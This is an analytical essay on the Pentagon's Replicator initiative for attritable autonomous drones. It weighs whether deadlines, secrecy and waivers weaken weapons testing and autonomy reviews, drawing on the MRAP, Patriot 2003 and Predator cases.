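The steering group first met in late September 2023, a month after the announcement. Some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing anything. Several combatant commands brought lists of systems they had already tried in pilot projects and volunteered to act as testbeds. The services then nominated systems, and in December Hicks approved a first group. She sent some nominations back for more development and analysis, and a few of those were in the second group, which she approved in the summer of 2024.

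The deferrals show that a nomination could fail, at least for a while. They would be stronger evidence if Hicks and Sherman gave the reasons. Deferring a system because its targeting is unreliable would show that the checks worked, but deferring it because the factory is too small would not.

Hicks told the reporters that Replicator would leave healthy programs alone, including attritable autonomous ones. Its leaders were looking for programs that could deliver sooner or in larger numbers with pressure from senior officials. This fits her account of the initiative as a way to remove obstacles. It also means that senior pressure fell on programs that faced some obstacle, and whether that was good depends on what the obstacle was.

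### Getting testers to "yes"

Hicks and Sherman list the offices whose decisions affect a program, starting with testers, then information officers and the officials in charge of requirements, policy and budgets. They accept that these offices' checks "might be vital" to producing the right system, but they object to making a program manager visit the offices one at a time over several years. They would rather have leaders work together, so that everyone "gets what they need to get to 'yes'".

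Attention from the top could strengthen testing as a check. Suppose Sedge's testers won't sign off because the Army has given them ten munitions and they want forty, plus a week on a range where they can jam the radio link. Ordinarily they would write a memo, and the program would wait. If the deputy secretary is chairing the meeting, the Army may supply the other thirty munitions, and another service may give up a week on its range. The testers would then get better evidence sooner.

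"Get to yes" could also describe a worse meeting, in which the tester is the last holdout and everyone knows the chair has publicly promised delivery by August. Hicks and Sherman don't describe a tester who refused to agree, or one who asked for more and got it, so their history doesn't show which kind of meeting was more common.

Some of what testers need, such as another range when the existing ones are full, is also hard to get by putting everyone on one call. The Belfer Center study, which draws on 29 interviews, lists testing facilities, ranges and simulators among Replicator's four key challenges.

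The same study lists a greater tolerance for risk among the five things that helped Replicator. This may only mean that officials were willing to lose money on companies that failed to deliver. Kumar described such bets on new firms that might not reach large-scale production in two years. But if officials also accepted weapons with less evidence behind them, Replicator didn't simply speed up the work around the checks. The study sets aside the risks of autonomous weapons, so it doesn't help much in choosing between these readings.

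The word "barriers", which Hicks used for the things that Replicator removed, is similarly ambiguous. She told the Defense Writers Group that the risk to a program could come from manufacturing, software design or the requirements process, and that she and Grady could order people to remove barriers. None of her examples was a test or a legal review. However, Hicks and Sherman also describe the deputy secretary's role as removing "policy, organizational, and process barriers", and Directive 3000.09 is a policy. Nothing in their history suggests that they meant the directive, but they don't explain how officials were to tell safeguards from needless obstacles, which can look much alike because both delay weapons.

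In one area, Replicator's leaders added a check. Before publicly naming a company as a supplier, they reviewed its cybersecurity and made sure it had signed up for free protection from the National Security Agency. Hicks and Sherman write that getting some companies to do this was harder than it sounds. This shows that the leaders would work for a safeguard they believed in, although this one mainly delayed announcements, so it put little strain on the deadline.

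### What "existing authorities" covers

One reporter at the Defense Writers Group told Hicks that Replicator seemed to be about "circumventing" the normal process so that a few people could pick winners from systems already in the pipeline. Hicks replied that people were used to one way of buying weapons, with a formal program that outsiders could follow through the budget, but that Congress had already authorized others, including the middle-tier pathway and a separate one for software. She said Replicator was a response to lawmakers' complaints that the Pentagon wasn't using its full powers. By August 2024, according to Air University, more than 200 programs had used those two pathways, and some had cut up to six years from their delivery times.

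Hicks's reply deals well with the accusation that Replicator broke the rules, but it does less to show that the program's weapons received the usual scrutiny. Officials could skip a good deal of that scrutiny using only the powers they already had. They could use the middle-tier pathway, which worried the testing officials who spoke to GAO, and the deputy secretary could waive the senior review.

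### "Don't mistake this for concurrency"

In her August 2024 speech, Hicks anticipated the objection that the Pentagon has a bad history of doing things in parallel. "Don't mistake this for concurrency," she said. She added that Replicator was not like building fighter jets before their design was finished, which she associated with "acquisition malpractice".

Concurrency here means setting up production before the design is final. Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) describes how the Air Force used it in the 1950s to get ballistic missiles to combat units faster. The results impressed people at the time, and soon after becoming Air Force secretary in December 1959, Dudley Sharp suggested extending the method to all weapons. The danger is that engineers may find a flaw after the factory has built it into hundreds of machines.

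Mistakes do more damage under concurrency than under parallel approvals. If three offices read Sedge's file at once and one objects, the other two lose a couple of days. Suppose instead that the Army builds 1,000 Sedges at a hypothetical $50,000 each, and testers then discover that the seeker confuses tanks with tractors. The Army has $50 million worth of munitions to repair or scrap, and a strong incentive to decide that the seeker is good enough.

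Hicks's distinction leaves out the case where the design is finished but production starts before testing ends. If units still wait for the test results before they use the weapon, the Pentagon is risking only money. Using the weapon sooner weakens the check, because it also puts at risk whatever the weapon might hit.

Replicator doesn't fall entirely on Hicks's side of the line. Kumar recalled that the Switchblade munition was still being produced in single digits when Replicator's leaders chose to scale it up. They planned to increase production while feedback was arriving from Ukraine, and to adapt the munition as units came off the line. This seems fairly mild for a weapon already in combat use, and it resembles a carmaker improving a model between batches. General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps who spoke at the same event, went further and recommended giving troops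 "a 60% solution" and letting them find out what works. That may be good advice for a reconnaissance drone, but it means fielding a system before its design is finished.

The Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a project to make long-range strike cheaper, is harder to reconcile with what Hicks said. It belonged to Replicator's second group, which Hicks announced in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024). Four companies were then still supplying prototypes, and the Air Force and DIU planned to develop and demonstrate different designs "over the next year". But according to the same announcement, the selected capabilities would reach the field by August 2025, nine months later. If the design work took the full year, the Air Force would have to start production before that work ended or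 miss the deadline. T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until mid-2025, later described the project as more developmental than the others. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon included a few longer-term projects in its list and didn't really expect them on time.

Software is a bigger problem for Hicks's distinction because it is never really finished. Hicks told reporters in 2023 that software improves much faster than hardware and that an attritable platform is "largely a bus", meaning that it carries the technology that matters. The Pentagon could settle a drone's airframe design before ordering thousands, but it wanted the software to keep changing. In Replicator's second group, it particularly emphasized programs that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines. In August 2025, the month of the deadline, Kumar said the department was still integrating and testing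 this software in increasingly complex trials.

Hicks could reasonably reply that a unit can receive drones with simple, already tested software and get more advanced software after separate tests. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition*, a review of past programs, lists fielding capabilities in planned increments as one of five conditions that help parallel development succeed. But then someone has to check every increment, because finishing the original design before production doesn't show that anyone reviewed the version troops are using two years later.

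### The mine-resistant trucks

Hicks and Sherman's main precedent is Gates's crash program to buy mine-resistant trucks, known as MRAPs. Gates recalled that no senior official, civilian or military, supported the proposal, but he made it the Pentagon's top acquisition priority the same day. Casualties were about 75 percent lower among troops in MRAPs than among troops in Humvees.

Hicks and Sherman quote GAO's 2009 testimony to Congress. Besides proven technology, GAO credited the use of commercially available products and the Pentagon's decision to keep operational requirements to a minimum. It described the overlap of production, testing and fielding as "a concurrent approach". So in the example Hicks's side likes best, troops received the trucks while testing was still going on. That doesn't contradict Hicks's promise about finishing designs, because the trucks were close to ready-made.

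That was a reasonable risk for an armored truck, because troops were already driving over bombs in worse vehicles. Testers can learn much of what they need to know about the hull by blowing up a few trucks, since steel behaves roughly the same in Iraq as on a test range, and mechanics can fix a door that jams.

Unlike an armored truck, an autonomous loitering munition has software that selects targets, and its behavior depends on what its sensors pick up. A hundred successful attacks on a desert range may therefore reveal little about how it would behave in a harbor full of fishing boats. An enemy can also study the munition and build decoys to fool it. A faulty truck mostly endangers the troops inside, but a munition that picks the wrong target may kill people who had no part in the decision to take the risk. Programmers can correct software more easily than mechanics can rebuild a hull,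 but the corrected software also needs testing.

The reasons for hurrying were also different. Troops were dying in Humvees, so the Pentagon could estimate from casualty reports how many more would be killed or hurt in another month of delay. Hicks wanted Replicator to help deter a war with China that hadn't started. Delay might do great harm if that war came, but nobody could say how the harm from a month's delay compared with the benefit of a month of extra testing.

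The comparison with the trucks fits some parts of Replicator better than others. It fits a camera drone well, and it fits a munition with a combat record whose operator picks every target somewhat less well. It fits worst for the software that lets machines work together with little human help. Kumar called the decision to invest in that software one of the most important that Replicator's leaders made.

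Hicks and Sherman are fairly careful with the precedent. They quote a former manager of the Marine Corps's MRAP program, who thought most programs could never match its steady support from the top and "almost unlimited budget". They use the trucks mainly to show how much a determined leader can get done, and the example suits that purpose. But it provides very little evidence that the Pentagon can safely test autonomous weapons while already handing them to troops.

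### What would show that the view is right

Replicator's leaders need to show that they saved time by shortening waits. The figures on selection and contracting partly show this, but a comparison of the tests would be stronger evidence. If Replicator's weapons went through as many trials as similar weapons outside the initiative, in equally difficult conditions, it would be hard to argue that speed had reduced assurance much.

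They also need to show that the technology was mature, and that someone with no stake in the answer had judged it so. RAND calls an honest, independent assessment of technological maturity the most important condition for parallel development. Replicator's first assessment came from the small team planning the initiative. Hicks and Sherman credit Michael Horowitz with especially influential advice on what was feasible in two years. Horowitz had presented the new Directive 3000.09 to reporters that January, so at least one of the planners knew the rules on autonomous weapons very well. But he and his colleagues were helping to design Replicator, and the services were nominating their own systems, so neither group was independent.

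The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a Pentagon program that tested prototypes in joint experiments, comes closer to what RAND recommends. Only nine of its first 23 projects proved mature enough to hand over to the services for further development and production, which shows that the program could reject projects. Breaking Defense quotes Hicks praising the program's "rigor" in judging what was ready to scale. However, only some of Replicator's systems came from the program, and a prototype can be ready for mass production without being safe to use in an autonomous mode.

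Evidence that testers or lawyers had stopped something would greatly strengthen this view. Even one documented case in which Replicator missed a delivery date because the steering group backed a tester who wanted more trials would count for more than general statements about collaboration. So would records showing that units didn't use a weapon, or a major software update, until the relevant checks were complete.

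For any weapon that met the definition of autonomous and fit no exemption, the leaders would have to show that the senior review took place at both stages. Working in parallel could make part of that review much faster, because the three officials could read the request at the same time, question the program manager on one call and sign that afternoon. But they would still need test results, and collecting those could take months.

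## The view that deadlines, secrecy and waivers weaken the checks

Some human rights groups, arms control groups and researchers expect a program like Replicator to weaken the checks on its weapons even if everyone follows the rules. They worry that a tester will settle for fewer trials, or that a service will decide its borderline drone doesn't need the senior review. No single critic makes the whole argument, but it has four premises:

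1. A public deadline makes delay costly for the officials who have to approve weapons.
2. Secrecy removes the outside pressure that might make a hasty approval costly too.
3. An undefined standard of human judgment and a waiver for urgent need let officials approve weapons with less scrutiny without breaking any rule.
4. Large numbers of drones and jammed radio links push designers to add autonomy after the Pentagon has bought the hardware.

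If all four premises are true, Replicator's weapons would reach troops with less evidence behind them than the same weapons would on a slower schedule. The first matters most, because officials who aren't under pressure have little reason to use the loopholes.

The advocacy group Public Citizen argues against Replicator by name in *A.I. Joe*, its report on military AI. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic supply most of the argument about Directive 3000.09. Some members of Congress share parts of the worry. Congress now requires notice of waivers, and Senator Ruben Gallego has raised related concerns in a letter.

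### What the Associated Press reported

Three months after Hicks announced Replicator, the Associated Press published *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an investigation of the Pentagon's work on AI. It reported that the initiative would probably speed up hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. Scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials largely agreed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but outside experts expected faster computing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors. A Pentagon spokeswoman wouldn't say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

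SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's AI Initiatives Accelerate Hard Decisions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* quotes Jane Pinelis, the Pentagon's former chief of AI assurance. She said testers were still assuming they had time to be rigorous, but if they were less than ready when the time came to act, "somebody is going to be forced to make a decision". She also said the Pentagon was struggling to hire people who could test AI because it can't match the salaries computer scientists earn elsewhere.

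Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, trusted only wholly defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx anti-missile system on ships, to operate autonomously. He worried more about weapons that don't work as advertised or that kill civilians or friendly troops than about weapons making their own decisions. Craig Martell, who held the top AI job at the time, promised that a trained person who understood a system's limits would always be responsible for it. He said he trusted his own car's adaptive cruise control but not the technology meant to keep it in its lane.

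Others gave reasons to think the decisions were further off. Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, said the Pentagon's AI mostly helped people make sense of information. Shield AI, a drone company, expected to have an autonomous swarm of at least three aircraft ready in a year, and its technology chief said larger swarms would take longer.

These were forecasts, made before Hicks had approved Replicator's first systems, and nobody in the article described an official skipping a check. Pinelis's comment is the most useful for the critics because she identified a way the checks could weaken. If the Pentagon has too few testers and a fixed deadline, someone has to decide with whatever evidence is available.

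### Deadlines and secrecy

Suppose a reviewer has doubts in July 2025 about Sedge, the hypothetical loitering munition. Holding it up would have consequences within weeks, because the deputy secretary has publicly promised delivery by August. If the reviewer approves it and the seeker is faulty, nobody may find out until there is a war, and the reviewer will probably have changed jobs by then.

Ordinary programs have a milder version of this problem. Hawley (2017) describes it in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on air defense systems as an Army psychologist. Most of the serious evaluation comes just before a major milestone, when engineers have nearly finished the design. Program offices mainly track schedule and funding, so they rarely have the time or money to redesign and retest a system.

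Replicator's leaders can fairly reply that their target was for the whole initiative, not any particular weapon. They needed thousands of systems of some kind, so they could drop a troubled munition and buy more camera drones. This reduces the pressure to approve any one weapon, but it helps less near the deadline, when factories no longer have time to produce a substitute.

Critics also object to the secrecy around Replicator. According to Public Citizen, 14 civil society groups wrote to ask whether the initiative would involve autonomous lethal force, and the Pentagon declined to reply. Hicks and other officials said they were withholding details to avoid tipping off adversaries.

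That is a reasonable ground for hiding a drone's range or the number bought, but a weaker one for refusing to say how many weapons have gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it, so the department could evidently give out that number without exposing anyone's designs. But by January 2023, an official asked the same question would say only that he couldn't comment on individual weapons.

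Secrecy toward the public doesn't stop testers and lawyers with security clearances from doing their jobs. Congress can also ask questions in private, although Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, summarizing an August 2025 Congressional Research Service analysis, reports that classification complicated its oversight too. So the second premise is true of Replicator, but it shows only that outsiders couldn't add to the pressure for caution, not that insiders felt none.

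### Lawful ways to reduce scrutiny

The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" resembles an earlier requirement that, in Hawley's experience, had little effect. For roughly 20 years, he writes, the military's automated air and missile defenses had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Developers and commanders would confidently say they had met the requirement when they had done little more than put someone at the console. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems, similarly finds that human control over them has in some situations become effectively meaningless.

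Defenders of Directive 3000.09 can answer that simply having a person at a console wouldn't meet the senior review's detailed criteria. This is a strong answer for weapons that go through the review, but not for semi-autonomous ones, which the military service mostly judges for itself.

A waiver is a more obvious way to avoid the review. Hicks had argued from the start that the United States urgently needed Replicator's drones, so her staff could have justified one on grounds of urgent military need without much trouble. Public Citizen objects that the Pentagon won't report whether it has granted any waivers, but the group doesn't identify one. A waiver also puts the deputy secretary's name on the decision to skip the review, which is a drawback for a cautious official. An official who wanted less scrutiny would probably find it easier to classify the weapon as semi-autonomous, which requires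 no waiver.

### Autonomy added after purchase

The case for the fourth premise begins with the time soldiers need to judge targets. Suppose the Army launches 1,000 Sedges over an hour, each finds three possible targets, and a soldier needs 30 seconds to judge each target. That is 25 hours of work, so the Army needs 25 soldiers who do nothing else, take no breaks and have perfect radio links. If it has only five, they must judge each target in six seconds, leave most of the munitions idle or let the software choose.

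Jamming the link removes even the six seconds. A munition that has lost its link can attack a target someone has already selected, abort the attack, or select its own target. A commander who has paid for 1,000 munitions and sees most of them abort will want them to select their own targets, which a software update can enable without new hardware.

Public Citizen adds that machines in a swarm will coordinate in ways that people can't foresee or follow in real time. It infers that Replicator was probably meant to send such a swarm against China's air defenses, but admits considerable uncertainty about the plan. Some critics went beyond the evidence. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) presented the initiative as a plan to field vast numbers of AI-controlled weapons, but Hicks had spoken of autonomous systems, which include unarmed boats and sensor pods.

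One objection to the premise is that Directive 3000.09 already extends the senior review to weapons that gain an autonomous mode, although it relies on the service to report the change. Shield AI's modest forecast also suggests that the software may not be ready, despite the pressure toward autonomy. The premise is therefore more convincing about the years after Replicator's deadline than about the two years before it.

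### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defense system that uses a radar and a computer to identify threats and guide missiles to them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The inquiries that followed show in unusual detail how a weapon can go through years of testing and still reach troops with faults that testers had found.

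The first aircraft was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles covered many models from around the world and were so broad that a descending bomber met them.

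Two further safeguards failed. The Tornado should have answered an electronic "friend or foe" signal, but its equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could check the encrypted version of the signal but hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

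The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defense and fired. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without firing. According to Hawley, that precaution failed on 2 April. Interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the false missile's expected position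 and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a different account. In its summary, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said that two batteries and a command center had each mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the center ordered the launch. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, and the public record doesn't settle it.

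The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But it found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not skies with many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so if the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

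The actual rate was two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. To be 95 percent confident of a rate that low, testers would need around 60,000 trials in a row without an error, so no test program could have measured it directly. But testers did find the individual faults. The board noted that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, quotes Scharre's finding that operational testers had also identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training.

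Training had meanwhile got worse. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes an Army briefing which acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skills for tracking aircraft. Hawley had warned about overreliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

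### How far the Patriot case applies to small drones

The clearest parallel is the operator who approves whatever the computer recommends. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre points out that the Patriot that hit the Tornado needed human approval to fire, so having a person in the loop did not prevent the strike. Sedge's operator could fail in the same way, particularly with six seconds per target. A drone unit under jamming may also be as isolated as the Patriot battery was, and drones that share targets could reinforce each other's errors, as the two batteries did in Central Command's account.

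But holding fire is less dangerous for a loitering munition than it seemed to the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was about to kill them. Nobody is aboard Sedge, and the Army can accept losing it, so its designers can program it to break off whenever the target's identification is uncertain. Its operator may also have live video of the target, while the Patriot crew had a symbol on a screen. On the other hand, friendly aircraft carry equipment that is supposed to identify them, and a farmer's truck doesn't.

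The case also gives limited support to the critics' first premise, because Patriot wasn't a rushed program. Raytheon, its main contractor, won the contract to modernize its software in 1985, 18 years before the shootdowns. *Machine Failing* blames the slow, sequential way the Pentagon develops software, in which users try a system only when it is too late to change the design. It finds that frequent updates based on users' feedback reduced risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Replicator's defenders could fairly cite this as evidence that a faster program can be safer. But feedback helps only if someone acts on it, and a deadline can make that harder, as a finished design can.

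The senior review might not have caught Patriot's problems either, because the 2023 directive would probably exempt both the system's semi-automatic and automatic modes. The checks that mattered in 2003 were testing, training and the willingness to fix known faults, so critics who concentrate on the senior review may be focusing on the wrong check.

### Evidence that would count against the critics

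Test records as thorough as those of similar weapons outside Replicator would support Hicks's side against the critics, as would proof that the services had fixed serious faults before fielding. Records of software updates would help test the fourth premise by showing whether any weapon gained an autonomous mode after purchase and, if so, whether the service sought approval. A published count of reviews and waivers would address much of the complaint about secrecy, even if it didn't name the weapons.

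The Pentagon's silence shouldn't count as evidence for either side, though critics tend to treat it as a sign that something is wrong. Outsiders would hear just as little if every weapon had passed every check.

A clean safety record wouldn't prove much either, at least until troops have used the drones heavily. Patriot crews shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, though there were reports of close calls. Hawley writes that the Army took that record as a reason to trust the automatic mode, and then cut its crews' training.

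## The view that the checks themselves are too slow

Hicks hoped to field drones quickly by cutting the delays around the Pentagon's checks. Some defense analysts and officials think this doesn't go far enough. In their view, the Pentagon designed its budgeting, testing and approvals for ships and crewed aircraft that last for decades. They think attention from senior officials can't make these processes suit a drone that an enemy may learn to jam within weeks. They agree with Replicator's critics that speed conflicts with the existing checks, but they would rather change the checks than slow the program.

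A House subcommittee heard an early version of this argument on 19 October 2023, seven weeks after Hicks's announcement. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), contains testimony from William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, and Paul Scharre. Greenwalt, the bluntest of the three, said Replicator would fail unless the Pentagon took it outside the normal acquisition and budget rules.

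Complaints like this often combine three claims: that budgeting is too slow, that testing is too slow, and that the autonomy review is too slow. Each claim needs its own evidence and has its own remedy. If Congress let the Pentagon move money more freely, the Pentagon could field a drone years sooner without skipping any tests. Abolishing the senior review wouldn't speed up a camera drone, because camera drones don't require that review.

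### Budgeting

All three witnesses thought the Pentagon takes too long to decide what to buy and to pay for it. Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD's Replicator Program*, gave the normal timetable for a technology that is already mature. The formal requirement takes two to three years, the budget another three, and the competition to choose a company almost two. The winner then needs 18 to 24 months to build a production line. These steps, none of which is testing, take roughly eight to ten years in total.

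At the hearing, Greenwalt put the total for major programs at almost 20 years, though small drones should take far less.

Going outside the normal rules mostly meant using powers that Congress had already granted. One lets the Pentagon shift up to $800 million to urgent needs and notify Congress afterwards. Another allows flexible contracts that officials can sign in about 30 days, without protests from losing bidders. Hicks also wanted to rely on existing powers, so she and Greenwalt agreed more than his language suggests. But he thought officials had burdened these powers with old procedures, and he doubted they would use the powers at the necessary scale.

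Clark objected more to what the requirements process produces. In *House Armed Services Committee*, his written testimony, he compared the Pentagon to a parcel company that wants robots in its warehouse. The company can try to build a machine that does everything a worker does, which has repeatedly failed, or it can buy simple carts that already work to move the parcels and leave the picking to people. Clark wanted Replicator to take the second approach by combining existing drones with existing forces instead of spending years developing better ones. For example, the Air Force could use its planned drones to jam enemy radars instead of expecting them to evade defenses and deliver weapons.

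This would save development time, but Clark warned that the Pentagon is bad at getting different services' machines and software to work together. He thought Replicator's plan to buy drones and leave that job to the services was one of its main weaknesses.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took up the argument about slowness in his memo of 10 July 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. He wrote that new technologies "require new funding lines", and he let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones for their own units.

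The claim about budgeting is the best supported of the three. Hicks and the Belfer Center's researchers reached much the same conclusion, and Replicator's fastest contracts showed that officials could shorten this stage.

### Testing

After the hearing, Representative Richard McCormick asked Greenwalt and Clark in writing whether the Pentagon could fully test thousands of drones and validate their safety within two years. "Plain and simple the answer is no," Greenwalt replied. He said testers were used to systems that had spent decades in development and several years in small-scale production.

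Clark answered yes, but said testing could be Replicator's most significant challenge because troops would keep changing how they used the drones. He proposed testing digital models of the drones and holding live trials mainly where the models' results were uncertain. He and Greenwalt disagreed less than their answers suggest, since both thought the Pentagon would have to test differently.

Greenwalt also wanted a different standard. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on whether a system is "effective" and "suitable", which roughly means that typical troops can accomplish the mission with it and keep it working in the field. Greenwalt would instead ask the operators whether the system is more useful than what they had before. He argued that software is never finished, so testing should continue for as long as troops use the system.

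Suppose the Army requires Sedge, the hypothetical loitering munition, to hit 90 percent of its targets, and it hits 70 percent. If the unit's existing weapon hits 20 percent, Sedge fails the Army's requirement but easily passes Greenwalt's test. Passing Sedge seems right if its misses land in empty fields, but if they land on farmhouses, the operators' opinion of it isn't enough. A usefulness standard could also count harm to bystanders, but someone would have to measure that harm.

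Hegseth made the claim about testing more forcefully than either witness. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote. He ordered faster operational testing, required the boards that approve arming small drones to respond to requests within 30 days, and said battery certifications should take no more than a week. With few exceptions, he also exempted drones of up to 55 pounds from the services' airworthiness requirements.

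Some of this is compatible with careful testing. A board can reject a request within 30 days, and Hegseth told the services to budget for drone testing and designate at least three national ranges for drone training. His instructions on incentives are more worrying. He wanted the department to rate contracting officers and program executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness, and did not mention whether the drones were safe or reliable.

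### The autonomy review

None of the witnesses said that the senior review under Directive 3000.09 takes too long. Clark came closest when he told the subcommittee that the new rules on autonomous weapons would force Replicator to work out complicated ways of controlling its drones, so that commanders and operators could decide whether to use them lethally. He expected the software work to continue after the drones were fielded. His complaint was about engineering, and eliminating the three officials' signatures wouldn't resolve it.

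Scharre urged the Pentagon to accept "good enough" drones that it might replace after a few years. He was talking about cost and design, and he didn't ask for a looser review.

Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the directive. He let colonels test autonomous small drones only if the drones were non-lethal and the tests took place in controlled environments. He also told the services to change or delete their own policies that overregulate small drones, but that order doesn't cover the directive, which is a department-wide policy.

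But Hegseth also wanted software updates within hours and AI models that programmers could retrain every night. If nightly retraining often changed Sedge's targeting software enough to require new approvals, the review couldn't keep up. This is the best argument for the third claim, although neither Hegseth nor the witnesses made it.

There is little evidence about how long a review takes. The old complaint that the 2012 directive was a bureaucratic barrier shows a reluctance to start reviews, not that they took a long time.

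### The Predator drone

Greenwalt used the Predator as a case study in the Pentagon's resistance to outside ideas. The engineer Abe Karem developed its technology in a garage with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but his company went bankrupt when the military didn't follow up. The Predator is an even better example for people who distrust the Pentagon's tests.

The Predator was a slow surveillance drone that a crew flew from a ground station. It began as a demonstration project in 1994 and flew over Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999. During the Kosovo war the Air Force decided to add a laser for marking targets, which took three weeks, according to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011).

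Air Force testers didn't hold the Predator's initial operational test until October 2000, in Nevada. In September 2001 DOT&E concluded that the system was neither operationally effective nor suitable. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) summarizes the reasons:

- **Weather.** Even rain interfered with missions. Crews couldn't use the de-icing wings during the test because the program office had discovered an unsafe flight profile.
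- **Accuracy.** When the drone was more than 10,000 feet from a target, its errors in locating the target were about twice what the Air Force allowed.
- **Coverage.** The Air Force wanted a unit to keep watch over an area 400 nautical miles away for 75 percent of the time. Testers estimated that it could manage 60 percent, and only with a confusing procedure for swapping one drone for another.
- **Maintenance.** The aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, but its flights were supposed to last at least 20.
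- **Ease of use.** Crews found the system difficult to learn. Testers filed 16 reports of mission-critical deficiencies, many of them about how people interacted with the equipment.

Bad weather and range restrictions cut the test's flying hours to nearly half of those planned. Nobody asked the aircrews and planners who would use the Predator's pictures for their opinion, which Greenwalt would have wanted to know.

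The Air Force's own testers acknowledged most of the same faults but called the Predator effective and suitable, with reservations. DOT&E thought the faults did more damage to the missions in the Air Force's written requirements than those testers did. It said the drone seemed to do better in the field because commanders kept it within its known limits and crews had developed often cumbersome workarounds.

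After the attacks of 11 September, Predator teams were among the first American forces sent to Central Asia. Gunship crews could watch a Predator's live video on their way to a target and open fire when they arrived. *The Little Predator That Could* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) quotes an Air Force general who recalled reading the test report and thinking, "That's very interesting, because it's working well with us." Demand kept growing, and the hundredth Predator arrived in fiscal 2004, according to DOT&E.

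Later losses supported several of the testers' criticisms. By March 2002 at least three Predators had crashed in the Afghan theater, two of them because ice formed on their wings in clouds. The magazine explained that the cameras took poor pictures from high altitude, so crews had to fly lower, where ice forms. The satellite link also failed at times, but the testers had complained about a different radio.

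An Air Force study reported by FlightGlobal attributed 12 of 15 mishaps between 1997 and 2003 to mechanical failures, and 12 of the 15 crashes that did more than $1 million of damage between 2004 and 2006 to human factors. DOT&E had warned about both reliability and human factors, though the study's human factors included pilot skill and teamwork, which aren't simply design faults. The mishap rate also fell over time, and Fox News reported that many of the early equipment problems had been resolved, so the Air Force was evidently learning from use.

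The testers were right about the Predator's faults, but so were the commanders who still wanted it. DOT&E compared the drone with a list of requirements, while commanders compared it with satellite pictures that were often days old. Its history is good evidence for Greenwalt's usefulness standard, but weak evidence that testing delays useful drones, because the Air Force had used the Predator in two wars before the test and the bad report didn't ground it.

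DOT&E was also less rigid than Greenwalt described. In the same annual report, its director, Thomas Christie, said he wanted to tell decision makers what a system could do so far, instead of only passing or failing it at the end. He was already looking for programs whose testing could go faster because enough was known to show that they would help. In DOT&E's tests, the Predator's armed successor, the Reaper, went 32.8 hours between critical failures, against a requirement of 500. DOT&E called the requirement unachievable and judged the Reaper suitable anyway in March 2009.

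### Learning from a weapon's mistakes

The Air Force could learn from Predator crashes because they were obvious and nobody was aboard. Each aircraft cost about $2.5 million. After a crash, investigators could look for the cause, and the next crew could stay out of the clouds.

The Army learns less from using a loitering munition. Suppose Sedge, searching for targets by itself under jamming, mistakes a tractor for a tank. It destroys its own camera in the attack, and without a radio link the unit never sees the video, so the soldiers may record a destroyed tank. The people harmed by the attack know it hit a tractor, but they may be behind enemy lines, and the Army doesn't learn from the error.

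Christie warned more generally that there may be no time to "get it right" once troops have a weapon.

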